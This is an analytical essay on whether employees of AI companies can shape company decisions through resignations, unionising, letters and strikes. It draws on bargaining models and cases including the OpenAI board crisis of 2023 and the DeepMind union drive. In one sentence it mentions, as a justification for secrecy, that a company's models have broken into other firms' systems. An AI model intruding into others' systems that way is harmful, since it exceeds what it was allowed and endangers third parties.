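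Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen and wants people to prepare for Plan C, his name for everything that doesn't involve a pause. Under Plan C, much depends on whether the companies still employ people who take misalignment seriously. Telling all of them to leave makes a pause more likely but makes the outcome worse if there isn't one. He therefore thinks SURA makes sense mainly for people who believe that alignment is very likely to fail, at least under Plan C. He later argued for organising, which gives those who stay something to do besides their jobs.

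thezvi disagrees on both the ethics and the facts. He thinks Alexander asks the wrong side to justify itself, because the people building the technology are the ones who need an excuse. He also says that quitting while raising the alarm "obviously works". But he agrees that the practical differences are smaller than they look, since both men want a global pause.

The factual part can be written as a condition. Let a be the chance of a global pause, S the chance that humanity survives with one and s the chance that it survives without one. If public resignations add x to the chance of a pause and take y off survival without one, they help when, for small changes,

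x × (S − s) > (1 − a) × y

Suppose a is 10%, S is 90% and s is 50%. Resignations must then add 2.25 percentage points to the chance of a pause for every point by which they reduce safety. If s is only 10%, they must add about 1.1 points. So Alexander is right that pessimism about alignment favours leaving, but the answer also depends on x and y, which nobody has measured. The huge audience for Coxon's posts suggests that x can be above zero for a single resignation, but not how far above. This calculation won't persuade someone who thinks that building the technology is simply wrong.

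### How much a few people inside can do

The case for staying assumes that safety-minded employees get something done. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought that even ten such people inside a rushed and careless developer could make its models somewhat safer. He imagined them using about 3% of its computing power. Critics thought 3% was far too generous. Ten people among 1,000 researchers are 1% of the headcount, and one critic expected them to get about 0.3% of the computing power, because managers would value their work less than other people's. Critics also doubted that there were many useful safety measures that didn't make somebody else's job harder. They expected little from ten safety researchers picked at random, but more from ten chosen carefully.

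If this is right, the harm a resignation does to safety work inside a company depends heavily on which company it is. The tenth safety researcher at a careless company may be hard to replace, while the hundredth at Anthropic has many colleagues who would try the same things. But people who leave often know more than outsiders about what they could achieve by staying. Someone who resigns after two years of failing to get a monitoring system installed might not have succeeded in a third.

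Many people leave AI companies for reasons other than protest. In the discussion of Shlegeris's argument, one participant who had talked to many people who left said that most had found their companies unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Others pointed to about half a dozen people who had strongly criticised OpenAI as they left. Counting every safety researcher's exit as a protest would overstate how common such protests are.

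### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

By contrast, Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years writing about the risk of AI seizing power, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He wrote that in a wiser world, no company would be allowed to try building it.

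He joined anyway because he thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm, for example through alignment research, sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He also thought his own work could be worthwhile even if the company turned out to be harmful overall. He cared about slowing AI development too, but thought people could work towards it from inside as well as outside.

Carlsmith took the drawbacks of working at Anthropic seriously. He arranged in advance to write freely on most subjects, needing company approval only for writing about his work there. He planned to manage his finances so that he could leave, and said that being unable to write as he wished would be a strong reason to go. He was also wary of any case for working at Anthropic that relied on the company accepting crippling commercial losses for safety. That is an important limit because the demand that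 worried staff care about most, a long delay to a new model, might involve such losses.

Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, accused Carlsmith of selling out. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she argued that nobody who takes a job at Anthropic can claim to take safety seriously. Her rule would also discredit Hubinger, whose agreement made Coxon's warning harder to dismiss. But Carlsmith's position has a weakness too. He thought Anthropic might at some point have good reason to drop out of the race, and a reader, Michael Dickens, asked him what conditions would justify that. Someone who stays without settling such conditions beforehand can always find a reason to stay longer.

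### Separate resignations and a joint threat

The effect of leaving on management depends heavily on how people do it, though both sides often treat it as a single option. In the earlier example, each of the twelve researchers would cost the company $30 million by leaving. If they resign separately over a year, the company loses $360 million and never has a chance to keep them by conceding something, because each has already gone when management hears about it. Management might change course to keep the next person, but it would have to guess who that is and what they want.

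If the same twelve researchers threaten to leave together on 1 March unless the company delays a model, management can avoid the whole loss by agreeing. If they are certain to carry out the threat, any concession that costs less than $360 million is worth making, and that limit falls in proportion to the probability that they would leave. The selection effect doesn't occur if the company agrees, because the researchers stay, but it occurs in full if the company refuses and they leave.

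Separate resignations can still make a later joint threat more credible. Management may have assumed that nobody would give up unvested shares, but Coxon has shown that at least one person will. That should raise management's estimate of p in the bargaining condition. The twelve could cite his resignation as evidence, although he can no longer join them.

### Evidence that would favour leaving

The best evidence for leaving in public would be a company decision that changed soon after a resignation, with internal records linking the two. OpenAI's change to its exit terms comes closest, but it concerned the treatment of former staff, and the company gave up little by making it. A similar change to a decision about releasing a model would be much stronger evidence. Advocates of staying also need examples of launches that insiders delayed or safeguards they got installed. Employees often can't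 disclose these, which makes staying look less effective than it may be.

A company could measure the selection effect by surveying its researchers anonymously before and after a well-known resignation. If the increase in worry among those who stayed outweighed the worry lost through departures, the numerical example would support leaving. Marks's remark that senior staff at Anthropic are more concerned than others suggests that the company hasn't yet lost most of its worried people. But this is one manager's impression, and senior staff may be worried because they have seen more.

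Employees' freedom to speak now differs from company to company. Hubinger and Marks did not have to resign to say almost everything Coxon said, so an Anthropic researcher gains less by leaving than the anonymous OpenAI signatories of 2024 would have. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 makes leaving more attractive to employees there who want to speak. It would make sense for someone in Coxon's position, with a general warning but no confidential evidence, to try speaking out before resigning. The company's response would show whether employees are still free to object, and the person could resign afterwards.

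## The case that employees cannot decide the matter

The arguments for organising and for leaving in public both assume that staff can change what happens. Some sceptics think employees win only what more powerful people already wanted. Others think employees could win more, but not while they rely on letters. Still others think one company's decision hardly matters if its rivals carry on. Executives mostly argue that staff shouldn't have the final word.

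### Power borrowed from investors and executives

People tend to imply that employees cannot decide the matter more often than they argue for it. Curi's sources came close to this view when they said that executives were adapting to a political backlash. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) provides reasoning that supports it. When staff report that a profitable product does harm, managers usually have to choose between profit and ethics. But if the harm could damage the firm's reputation enough to threaten later profits, profit and ethics favor the same decision, and managers have a reason to act no matter who complains.

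In June 2020, 250 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. Microsoft ignored the request but soon restricted its facial recognition software. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes the years of work that had made this the "safe" choice. Academics had shown that such systems performed worse on women and people with dark skin, civil rights groups had campaigned against them, and tens of millions of people were protesting over the murder of George Floyd. IBM and Amazon also pulled back from facial recognition at about the same time. Three companies with different staff made much the same decision, which suggests that they were responding to the same outside pressure.

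Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the language of the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If so, the letter is poor evidence that staff can force a decision on OpenAI.

Borrowed power can still be decisive, though. Let E be the loss that customers, investors and politicians would impose if management refused. Management then concedes when

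p × L + E > C

In the earlier example, the company expected to lose $18 million from a public letter, and the contract was worth $100 million. If outsiders were already threatening a loss of $90 million, the letter would raise the total to $108 million and the company would drop the contract. Staff would have supplied only a sixth of the pressure, but without them the company would have kept the contract. If outsiders were threatening a loss of $110 million, the letter would make no difference because the company would drop the contract anyway.

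The sceptic's better point is that staff can't choose which issues they win. They can tip a decision when other people have nearly won the same demand, as with police use of facial recognition, but they don't have that help when few outsiders share their demand.

### Letters and stopping work

Some of the harshest criticism of letters comes from organisers. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who worked on electricity grids at Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped work on her own, using sick leave and holiday, the day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract in April. She also helped to organise a demonstration outside the office. She concluded that petitions were not enough, and the newsletter HR NEWS quotes her as saying,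 "We should have gone on strike this year".

Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* draws the same lesson from the failure of the 2026 petition, after which Google said it was "proud" to support national security. Workers found that what had worked in 2018 no longer did. But the comparison is imperfect, because about 4,000 people signed the 2018 petition and about 600 signed the later one. In 2018, nine engineers also refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win military work.

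Jane McAlevey, a labour organiser whose work Boag and colleagues apply to the tech industry, argued that "High concession costs require high power". A vocal minority could win the Justice for Janitors campaign because the concessions cost employers little. Hospital nurses who want a limit on patients per nurse may have to strike, because the hospital would need to hire more staff. McAlevey thought that hard fights like this required the support of a large majority. She also thought organisers should measure their support with small public actions before relying on it, such as asking workers to wear a union T-shirt, since if hardly anyone in a department will do that, few will strike.

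DeepMind's organisers are some way from that point. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at the company backed a bid for recognition in May 2026. Staff outside the union did not vote. The members were also considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work expected to improve core products such as the Gemini assistant. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that on 12 November two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot. By 1 December a vote was approaching for an office of about 1,200 people, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

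Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their models need continuous maintenance, but she didn't think a strike was close. Her claim is plausible for a strike by the engineers who keep a service running. It is weaker for a research strike, which would delay the next model while Google kept selling the current one to the Pentagon, so management might well expect to outlast it.

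### Competition between companies

Staff could also win everything they asked of their employer and still fail, because a rival might do whatever their company had given up. Many employees believe this. The signatories of the July letter accepted that no single company could slow down alone, citing "intense competitive pressure". Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and signed the letter, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

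Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. With invented numbers, the results for one company might be:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Each company gets one point more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each. If staff at one company threaten a strike that would take two points off its result if it races, it slows down. Its rival keeps racing, so its result falls from 1 to 0. If a government instead imposes a two-point fine on any company that races, both slow down and get 3 each.

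In Project Maven, an example from outside the model, Google's employees decided what their company did but didn't stop the programme. Google left in 2019 after its staff protested, but the Pentagon kept the programme going, and US forces have reportedly used it to choose targets in the war with Iran, according to Computer Weekly.

The argument has limits, partly because governments face the same dilemma. US policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, and they also have an economic reason to hesitate, since Axios links roughly 40% of the stock market to AI. Competition also matters only for demands that would put a company behind. A rival gains little if DeepMind lets an engineer decline a weapons project and gives the work to someone else. Even if only governments can bind the industry, staff can press them to act, as the July signatories did.

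### Management's case

Executives have a reasonable claim to make these decisions. They must satisfy investors, customers and regulators as well as employees. Unlike employees who sign a letter opposing a contract, they take the blame if the company loses the contract or breaks the law.

The staff who organise may not speak for their colleagues. Tom Hewett, a Google DeepMind spokesperson, told WIRED that the company had listened "to both those seeking to unionize and those opposed". Liguori's own account gives this some support. She saw broad agreement at DeepMind against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but called military use in general "a much more debated topic". Many of her colleagues thought the West had to defend itself against Russia and China. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind also argues that by law staff may bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts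 or technologies they work on.

OpenAI made the case for confidentiality when it explained why it had dismissed its three safety researchers. It accused them of "breaking the trust essential to our work", partly over work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). On 9 October its research leaders added that they forgave good-faith mistakes, encouraged critical debate and had never fired anyone for raising concerns (full note in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). A company whose models have broken into other firms' systems has good reason to control who sees its records. If every employee could decide what to share with outsiders, one person's bad judgement could expose everyone.

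The complaint about a veto came from a source outside OpenAI, close to the Trump administration, who told Curi that researchers had "neutered" the company and that it was no longer "a leader in driving policy". Policymakers were frustrated with AI companies that sometimes opposed regulation and sometimes supported it. An executive who must first win over a few star scientists can't easily make a deal with a government. Curi reported that researchers had also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon. But a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner, citing the safety accord it had just signed with the president.

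This complaint is hard to reconcile with the other sceptical views. If researchers really did neuter OpenAI, they have a great deal of power, and the complaint is that they shouldn't have it.

Management's assurances are also hard to check. OpenAI said that the breach went beyond what the three researchers had described, but it gave no details. One of them, Korbak, had written on 11 September that he was "very happy" to be allowed to criticise OpenAI, and the company fired him within three weeks. The timing doesn't prove that he was fired for his criticism, but colleagues may reasonably wonder whether he was.

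Security doesn't justify every restriction, either. Liguori published a DeepMind employment contract that barred researchers for life from sharing negative opinions of the company, even though people can share an opinion without revealing a secret. Steinhorn says the company is now looking to amend those clauses.

### What larger samples of staff action show

All of these arguments rely heavily on a few famous cases. The largest collection of other cases is the archive of Collective Action in Tech, an organising and research project that wants workers to become a "counter-power" to the industry. Its compilers searched news reports for words such as "petition" or "strike" within 25 words of terms such as "employee", and added cases from organisers, journalists and the public. To be included, an action had to involve at least two current or recent tech workers and reach beyond their own group.

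Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found over 300 collective actions between 2010 and 2020, of which 25 concerned AI. Nineteen of the 25 included an open letter, and ten protested against particular contracts. The only people who stopped work altogether were gig workers: Instacart shoppers and food-delivery drivers in China. Boag and colleagues studied 150 actions over ethical issues up to 2021 and counted 73 letters and petitions, 13 protest assemblies, 11 protest strikes and 9 new institutions such as unions.

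These counts show what workers tried, but neither team calculated how often each method succeeded. Boag and colleagues describe three campaigns in detail, chosen because they won. In one, 2,843 tech workers pledged not to help build a registry of Muslims in the United States. Companies including Google and Microsoft then made similar commitments, which was probably easy because nobody had yet ordered a registry. Even a full list of wins and losses could mislead. If workers save strikes for the demands that employers resist most, strikes could succeed less often than letters despite being the stronger method.

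*No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) does record outcomes, though for a different problem. It examined 71 incidents between 2008 and 2023 in which an employer's or platform's AI harmed its own workers. The employer fixed 26% of them. Where an algorithm managed workers who were hard to replace and they responded in some way, the rate was 86%. This fits the claim that scarcity gives staff leverage, but it rests on seven incidents, and the response was often a lawsuit or an internal complaint. Only about five of the 71 incidents (7%) involved collective action. The paper also gives overall fix rates of 43% to 54% for three types of harm, which are inconsistent with the 26% figure. These rates are probably a mistake, because they match the paper's figures for how common each type was.

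*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) draws on US newspaper reports of 153 actions by individuals and groups at Google and Microsoft. Abdalla thinks successes have become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that they can't cancel under staff pressure. If he is right, such contracts, signed before staff organise, make it harder for a company to concede later. He also asked current and recent employees who had taken part in activism to compare 37 possible actions. They generally thought riskier actions had more impact, with a correlation of 0.58, but only five people completed the full comparison, and they were judging from experience and opinion.

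The archive's coverage is also uneven. Its compilers searched only in English, and seven American companies accounted for 58% of the actions up to 2020. A private complaint that led a manager to drop a project would never appear in it. Anway reported in *Tech worker activism presents opportunities for building worker power* that more than 80% of the previous decade's actions had taken place since 2019, though growing press interest may explain some of that. The archive stopped at 506 actions, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022) lists it as "put to rest", so it doesn't cover the letters of 2026.

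### Points in dispute

Supporters of organising, supporters of leaving and the sceptics disagree mainly about six questions:

- Were staff decisive when they won? Organisers need some cases where the company would otherwise have refused. Sceptics think investors, executives or politicians would have produced the same result. People who favour leaving can accept much of this, since they want resignations to bring in outside pressure.
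- Do the gains last? A permanent staff group could object when a company goes back on its word, whereas former employees can only object from outside. Sceptics expect management to wait until attention fades.
- Can employees of rival companies act together? If they can, the argument from competition loses much of its force.
- Does evidence of danger change decisions? Safety researchers who stay are betting that it does. Many who leave think executives respond only once the public knows, while management says it already acts on such evidence.
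- Can companies punish organisers? Alexander expects scarcity and the law to protect them. OpenAI's dismissals make that less certain, even if its explanation is true.
- Will employees' leverage survive automation? DeepMind staff told Steinhorn that they want a union before companies can claim that AI could replace researchers too. A public warning from someone who has left depends less on whether the company still needs them.

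## OpenAI, November 2023: did the staff letter decide the outcome?

Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023 is probably the biggest win so far for employees of a frontier AI company. But Microsoft, other investors and many of OpenAI's executives also wanted him back, so the staff were decisive only if the others would have failed without them.

### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return. The nonprofit's board controlled both, and its duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. According to Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, investors agreed in writing that the founding charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

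Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board but did have approval rights over some major decisions. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, lists changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution among those decisions, but not the choice of chief executive.

Four directors dismissed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Altman and Greg Brockman held the other two seats.

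### From Friday to Tuesday

All times are Pacific. On the night of Thursday 16 November the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. At noon on Friday the board told Altman he was fired. Murati had warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes earlier. The board published a statement saying Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Staff met at 2 p.m. By that night Brockman, head of research Jakub Pachocki and a few other researchers had resigned.

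That weekend, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. If he was right about the timing, many people were ready to leave before anyone had publicly offered them another job.

At 7:42 a.m. on Saturday, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". At 8:25 p.m. he forwarded a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whose lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them on Monday morning.

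Nadella and other investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. On Sunday Murati told a director she planned to bring both men back. The board instead replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight, Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and some colleagues would join Microsoft.

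About five hours later, Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The staff letter appeared at around the same time, according to Read in *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*. It had about 500 names at first, more than 700 before noon and 747 by the end of the day. The board still refused. Late that evening, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that talks would resume in the morning, The Irish Times reported.

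On Tuesday Shear talked to the remaining directors while Altman texted with Microsoft's executives about candidates for a new board. GeekWire places the settlement in the evening but also reports a 2:38 p.m. message thanking everyone for their help, so the hour of the settlement is uncertain. OpenAI announced Altman's return later that night.

### The wording of the letter

In the letter, staff demanded that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", that every existing director then resign, and that Altman and Brockman return. Taylor is a technology executive, and Hurd is a former congressman who had once sat on OpenAI's board.

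The threat was slightly ambiguous. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) quotes the letter, in which the signers say they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join the Microsoft subsidiary. Later they write more firmly that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board agrees. "May choose" left each signer free to stay, which made signing easier but also gave the directors some reason to wonder how many would leave.

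The signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. They also complained that the board had "never provided any written evidence" for its allegations despite many requests, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*.

### What Microsoft's offer did to the board's choice

Microsoft's offer clearly raised p, the chance that staff would leave, in the bargaining condition p × L > C. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. That is about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees. The letter mentions only positions, though, so it is unclear how much signers knew about the equity.

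The offer also raised L for these directors. A board that cares about its mission might accept a large fall in the company's value, but if the staff went to Microsoft, Altman would lead much the same people in a company the nonprofit didn't control. The directors would lose the organisation and still fail to keep the work away from a man they didn't trust.

Conceding also had serious drawbacks. The board would have to reinstate a chief executive it had just accused of misleading it, and most directors would lose their seats. Future boards would learn that dismissing him might not work.

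The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, as Sutskever confirmed at the 2026 trial, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). In his earlier deposition, he said that the other directors supported the merger more than he did, and that the talks soon ended over practical obstacles raised by Anthropic. A merger would have lowered L by giving the nonprofit's directors a working AI company even if their own staff left, but it would probably have needed Microsoft's approval.

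Some invented numbers illustrate how these forces could have combined. Suppose the directors would give 100 points to keeping their staff under a new chief executive, and 0 to an empty company with the staff at Microsoft. L is then 100. If they would give 10 points to accepting every demand and 40 to a compromise, C is 90 for accepting every demand and 60 for the compromise.

| Situation | p | p × L | All demands (C = 90) | Compromise (C = 60) |
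|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither letter nor job offer | 0.3 | 30 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Job offer only | 0.5 | 50 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Letter only | 0.5 | 50 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Letter and job offer | 0.8 | 80 | Refuse | Accept |

With these numbers, the letter and the job offer were both decisive, because removing either would have changed the result. The result also required a softer demand. If the job offer alone had convinced the directors that p was 0.65, they would have accepted the compromise without the letter.

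The actual sequence of events fits the last row fairly well. The board was still refusing on Monday night, when all but 23 employees had signed. On Tuesday it agreed to a deal that gave the signers less than they had asked for. But the directors may also have needed a night to accept that their staff were serious.

### The employees' own money

The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares in a tender offer (an arranged sale of shares in an unlisted company) that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close at the beginning of December, and the money had not yet arrived, according to *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023). Within hours of the dismissal, Thrive suspended the deal and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned, according to a copy of *The New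 Yorker*'s 2026 investigation on Readwise.

An employee who had hoped to sell $2 million of shares would probably lose the sale if the board won, even if she stayed at OpenAI. If Altman came back, she could sell. The tender offer therefore gave her a stronger reason to want him back and reduced what she would lose by resigning, which helped make the threat to resign credible. It didn't give her a reason to sign the letter rather than leave it to others, because she could sell her shares once Altman returned whether or not she had signed.

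Money probably doesn't fully explain why so many staff signed. OpenAI had been growing, so some employees presumably had few or no shares to sell. Only 23 employees didn't sign, so if 150 were in that position, at least 127 of them (85%) signed. They may have hoped to sell shares later, admired Altman, or not wanted to stay after most of their colleagues had left.

### Microsoft and the other investors

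Investors wanted the same outcome as the staff and had started pushing for it first. By Monday the pressure went beyond the threat of legal action. South China Morning Post reported that some investors were considering writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, which would have made it harder for the company to raise money and seemed designed to push the directors out.

However, Nadella and the venture firms had pressed the board through Saturday and Sunday, and it refused them and appointed Shear. The staff letter came only hours later. OpenAI's structure allowed the directors to resist investors, and investors who had agreed to put the charter before their own stakes may not have had a strong legal claim. This suggests that the staff added leverage that the investors lacked.

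Hetzner gives Nadella most of the credit, writing that he "forced the board's hand" with his job guarantee. But the guarantee could put pressure on the board only if staff were willing to take the jobs. Nadella testified in 2026 that he had been "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. He said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been losing them to competitors. So the staff's willingness to leave probably helped produce the offer, which then made it easier for more of them to leave.

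Microsoft might also have had leverage independent of the staff, since OpenAI relied on its money and computing power. GeekWire doesn't report any threat to withhold them in the messages it read. Musk's side selected those exhibits to support his case, so it would have had good reason to include such a threat. Microsoft could still have made one by phone, or the directors could have worried about losing its support without being threatened.

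Witnesses disagree about what Nadella asked for. He testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement, while McCauley recalled that he wanted to "restore things to as they had been". His influence over the new board is better documented. According to GeekWire, he objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their links to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella said that Altman had started the discussions about candidates and that the board could have ignored his own views.

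### Executives and the drafting of the letter

The letter was partly the leadership team's case against the board. It described how executives had negotiated "around the clock" and had suggested that the directors resign. Unlike most staff letters, it let employees side with their managers. Murati signed first, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an account of Karen Hao's book on OpenAI in the Chinese magazine 中国企业家杂志. She had been interim chief executive until the night before, so an engineer who saw her name could reasonably think that signing carried little risk.

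Murati still had doubts about Altman. In recorded testimony played at the 2026 trial, she said he told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She has since said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays that remark from Bloomberg, adds a comment from Toner's deposition that Murati was waiting to see which side would win, without realising that her own choice would decide it. If Toner is right, many of the 747 people who signed the letter were following Murati rather than deciding independently.

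McCauley testified that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Shontell also wrote on the Monday that, as she understood it, a venture firm had helped to draft the petition. She named neither the firm nor her source. If the report is accurate, the demands were less the employees' own than they appeared. But the firm's help would not explain why so many people signed, and the firm could not have carried out the threat itself.

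### Pressure to sign

Some employees who hesitated received pleading calls and messages from colleagues, according to the *New Yorker* copy on Readwise. Toner said in May 2024 that many staff had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Her account may be biased because she lost her board seat over the affair, but the fear is plausible. By Monday afternoon, fewer than 70 people hadn't signed the letter, and they might soon be working for Altman again.

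Granovetter's threshold model predicts a rush like this once enough names are visible. The social pressure also gave each employee a private reason to sign, which the tender offer did not. That makes the letter weaker evidence of what employees thought about the dismissal, but it may not have weakened the threat much, since someone who signs because colleagues are signing may well also leave if they do.

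### Sutskever's change of side

Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence to show the board what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". But on Monday he signed the letter against the board. He told the court in 2026 that this was a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt, and that "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed".

Sutskever's switch did not give Altman a majority, because the other three directors still opposed Altman's return and held out through Monday. But they had lost the support of their only colleague who worked at OpenAI and understood its research in detail, which must have made the case for the dismissal look much weaker to staff who were still deciding.

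His decision is hard to separate from the employees' actions. The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed him over the weekend to change his mind. He testified that he avoided the internet and was largely unaware of Microsoft's plan to hire Altman. If so, the fear that OpenAI would collapse moved him more than the job offer did. When he testified, he still owned a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion, so he had a financial interest in its survival as well as an attachment to it.

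### The board's failure to explain itself

The directors gave staff almost no information to judge the dismissal by. Shear said publicly that it was not over a specific disagreement about safety, but the board did not give the actual reason. An employee who might have supported the dismissal had an unexplained accusation as a reason to do so, and a well-known leader, a job offer and the loss of a share sale as reasons not to.

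The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without making a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or letting Altman respond. They had not expected to destabilise the company. They had not seriously considered p in the bargaining condition before they acted, and by Monday it was too late to reduce it.

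A fuller explanation from the board might have persuaded some employees not to sign the letter. But Sutskever and Murati knew far more than most signers about the complaints against Altman, and both signed because they feared for the company. Once employees expected OpenAI to collapse, evidence about Altman's honesty would not necessarily have persuaded them to stay. The board would have had to publish that evidence on Friday for it to have any chance of helping.

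### What the signers got

| Demand | Result |
|---|---|
| Reinstate Altman | He returned as chief executive but had no board seat until March 2024 |
| Reinstate Brockman | He returned as president, without his board seat |
| All directors resign | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left; D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor became chair; the economist Larry Summers joined and Hurd did not |

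Altman also accepted an investigation into his conduct, which became the WilmerHale review. He called the proposed board "bullshit" in a text to Microsoft's executives, but said he would accept it because he wanted to save OpenAI.

These were still very large concessions. Within five days, three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman were gone and he was running the company again. The change has lasted much longer than many concessions to staff. Altman kept his job, and WilmerHale's finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" helped him return to the board.

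### A safety check defeated, or a bad dismissal corrected

The most effective staff action on record removed directors who had just used their power to oversee a chief executive, which makes it an awkward precedent for people who want employees to restrain AI companies.

On one reading, the staff helped to defeat a safety check. OpenAI's founders had given the board control because they thought the technology might be too dangerous to leave to people with money at stake. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on social media. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, told the jury that a nonprofit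 board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission. WilmerHale agreed that the decision was within the directors' discretion.

Later testimony gives this reading some support. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, according to The Mendocino Voice. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the board had a safety background, Nadella replied that he didn't think safety had been the problem.

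The other reading is that employees corrected a badly handled dismissal. They had lost their chief executive, and perhaps the value of their shares, over an accusation the board wouldn't substantiate. WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Sutskever later acknowledged that the process had seemed rushed. Bret Taylor, by then OpenAI's chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith but "didn't anticipate some of the instability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). Staff who can object when directors act carelessly are a useful check.

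The review is limited evidence for this view, because a committee of the board that the crisis produced commissioned it, and OpenAI published only a summary. Its finding about safety is also narrower than it sounds. A board can worry about safety without objecting to a particular product, because it can't oversee safety if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells it. The trial didn't settle the matter, because the jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late.

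The directors may have had good reason to dismiss Altman and still have done it so badly that their staff could not support them. Most signers were in no position to judge the reason, so their letter is little evidence of whether it was a good one. It is better evidence of how much power the oversight structure had, since that structure allowed the board to ignore investors but gave it no way to keep employees who wanted to leave.

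### Evidence that would separate staff power from investor power

Investors tried and failed to get Altman reinstated over the weekend, so he probably would not have returned on Tuesday if the staff had been willing to stay without him. This is inferred from timing, and the effects of Microsoft's offer, the letter and the investors' legal threats are hard to separate because all three came within about a day.

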